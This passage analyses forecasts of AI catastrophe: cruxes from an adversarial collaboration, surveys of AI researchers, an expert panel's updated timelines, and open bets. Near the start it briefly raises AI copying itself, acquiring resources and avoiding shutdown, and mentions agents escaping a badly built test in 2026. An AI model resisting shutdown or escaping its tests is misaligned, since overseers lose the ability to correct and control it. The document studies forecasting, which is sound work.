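One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, because it would demonstrate abilities that had been theoretical. Without one, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have improved for years without gaining these abilities. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical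 pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

This sounds discouraging, but for a sceptic it is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let U be an AI catastrophe and C an event that might change someone's mind. The probability of both can't exceed the probability of U alone, so

$$P(U\mid C)\le\frac{P(U)}{P(C)}$$

If a sceptic gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance and some event a 20% chance, the event can't raise their forecast above 0.6% without contradicting those estimates. A single event could raise it to 20% only if the sceptic had thought that event at most 0.6% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and deliberately left them aside, because they wanted questions that would matter most on average. The 5% figure therefore doesn't mean that evidence could never move the sceptics much.

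The groups also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' minds. The break-ins of summer 2026 are closer than the Riemann proof to the evidence the sceptics wanted, but escaping a badly built test does not show that an agent can copy itself or avoid shutdown.

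Economic growth and most measures of AI's abilities, which take up much of the public argument, turned out to be poor cruxes. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned group gave it 88%. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

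Most of the disagreement disappeared when the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and broadened the definition of disaster to cover extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%. The sceptics, who by the usual definition are optimists about AI risk this century, put it at 30%. Several sceptics disliked being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

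Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a basis for forecasts.

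Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side this last difference favours. One suggested that it arises because people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while people who expect a break with it have to explain why. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. That reply became weaker in 2025, when it became clear how badly those forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

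Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect the conformity that Brock and Durlauf modelled. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' judgement and would take a change in their peers' views as a sign that something surprising had happened. If they are right, a change of position by a few respected people could matter a good deal, and it would be reasonable for the rest of the group to follow.

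### What repeated surveys pick up

Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people than these debates, but in far less depth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a survey of 738 researchers a year earlier, the date was 2060. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, stayed at 5%.

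Stuart Russell's argument about timing implies that a person can expect AI thirteen years sooner without thinking it more dangerous. But the 5% median may also be a less considered forecast than it looks. 5% is a convenient round number for "unlikely but worrying", and a person who chose it for that reason would have little cause to choose 6% the next year. The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority gave very high figures.

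The timeline forecasts are not very reliable either. Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 2047 when they asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when they asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. Someone who believes the first forecast should not expect another 69 years to pass before machines can do every job. If changing a few words moves the forecast by 69 years, a 13-year shift between two largely different samples is hard to interpret. Wording also affected the answers about risk. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

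About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. A news report could accurately describe this survey as showing either that most AI researchers are optimistic or that most think catastrophe is possible.

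Other surveys sound more reassuring because they ask a different question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which included the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that most of them did not have existential threats in mind. But someone who expects widespread AI-written misinformation next year and also puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably name misinformation.

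Opinions about policy are even harder to turn into forecasts. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so their results can't be read as a rise from 40% to over 50%. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of job losses or military uses, without having changed their estimate of the risk of extinction.

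### The same people, nine months later

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids one of these problems by surveying the same people each time. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of those who replied both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

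| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between them. They now expected some advances sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AGI was 2047, against the experts' 2050. They also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts expected this two years later. The superforecasters had been slowest to see AI's progress in 2022, but they were no longer clearly more sceptical about it than the experts.

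The panel as a whole moved by a fraction of a level, but some panellists moved much further in each direction. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level, having become much more impressed by AI's prospects, and 11% fell by more than a level.

Like Cotra, experts on the panel have kept underestimating AI in the short term. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 round, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours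 for an Anthropic model before that survey closed.

The panel asked about catastrophe only once, in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Both are below the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, but the new panel includes economists and policy researchers, so the lower figures may not mean that anyone has become less worried.

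Judging by the two conditional figures, experts consider a catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. An expert who doesn't yet know which to expect should hold a forecast somewhere between the two, so news of rapid progress should raise it by less than a factor of five. This group's risk forecasts therefore depend heavily on the pace of progress, whereas the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI and still saw little danger this century. The panel answered before the warnings of September 2026, METR's report on Anthropic and the Riemann proof. When the institute next asks about catastrophe, the results will show whether experts who now expect faster progress have raised their risk forecasts, as the panel's answers imply they should.

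### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may be persuasive but unfamiliar to many experts. Or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it, while those who find the subject silly stop reading early. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

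At a Harvard University event in March 2026, attendees filled in the same questionnaire before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

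Most of the change came from people with little prior familiarity, of whom 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident, especially those whose estimates had risen the most.

The audience was unusual, however. Its median before the event was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, although adding the word "unimpeded" probably explains some of the difference. Respondents chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so the median may have risen by only one range. No comparison group heard a different talk, and a questionnaire handed out at the end of the evening can't show what people thought a month later.

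The move from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The same change in odds would take the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration from 0.12% to 0.28%. Those sceptics spent 80 hours with the arguments, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. So it seems that a first encounter with the arguments can change people's forecasts considerably, while further discussion among people who already know them does very little. If so, average concern among AI researchers could keep rising as more of them hear the case for the first time, even if no well-known sceptic changes position.

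### Conditions and bets that are still open

The participants in the collaboration had to say in advance, with numbers, what would change their minds. Public figures on either side have seldom been that specific about the risk itself. Their clearest conditions concern what AI can do, such as the ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, which stays open until the end of 2027. A win for Brundage would count against Marcus's view of AI's abilities, but it would not settle the dispute about danger. Even people who agree that AI will become extremely capable give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The question of what trained systems actually pursue is a better crux for Alexander Turner and Paul Christiano, but they have no agreed test or deadline for answering it.

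In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not wipe out humanity by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he lost. Repaying double after thirteen years is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone short of cash might accept those terms without expecting any catastrophe, so the bet reveals less about Yudkowsky's probability of extinction than his writing does.

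Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's remaining questions will also resolve in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.1. The institute leaves open how far the group that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. Accuracy on the first 38 questions had no connection with beliefs about long-term risk, which suggests that the group should earn only a little extra trust.
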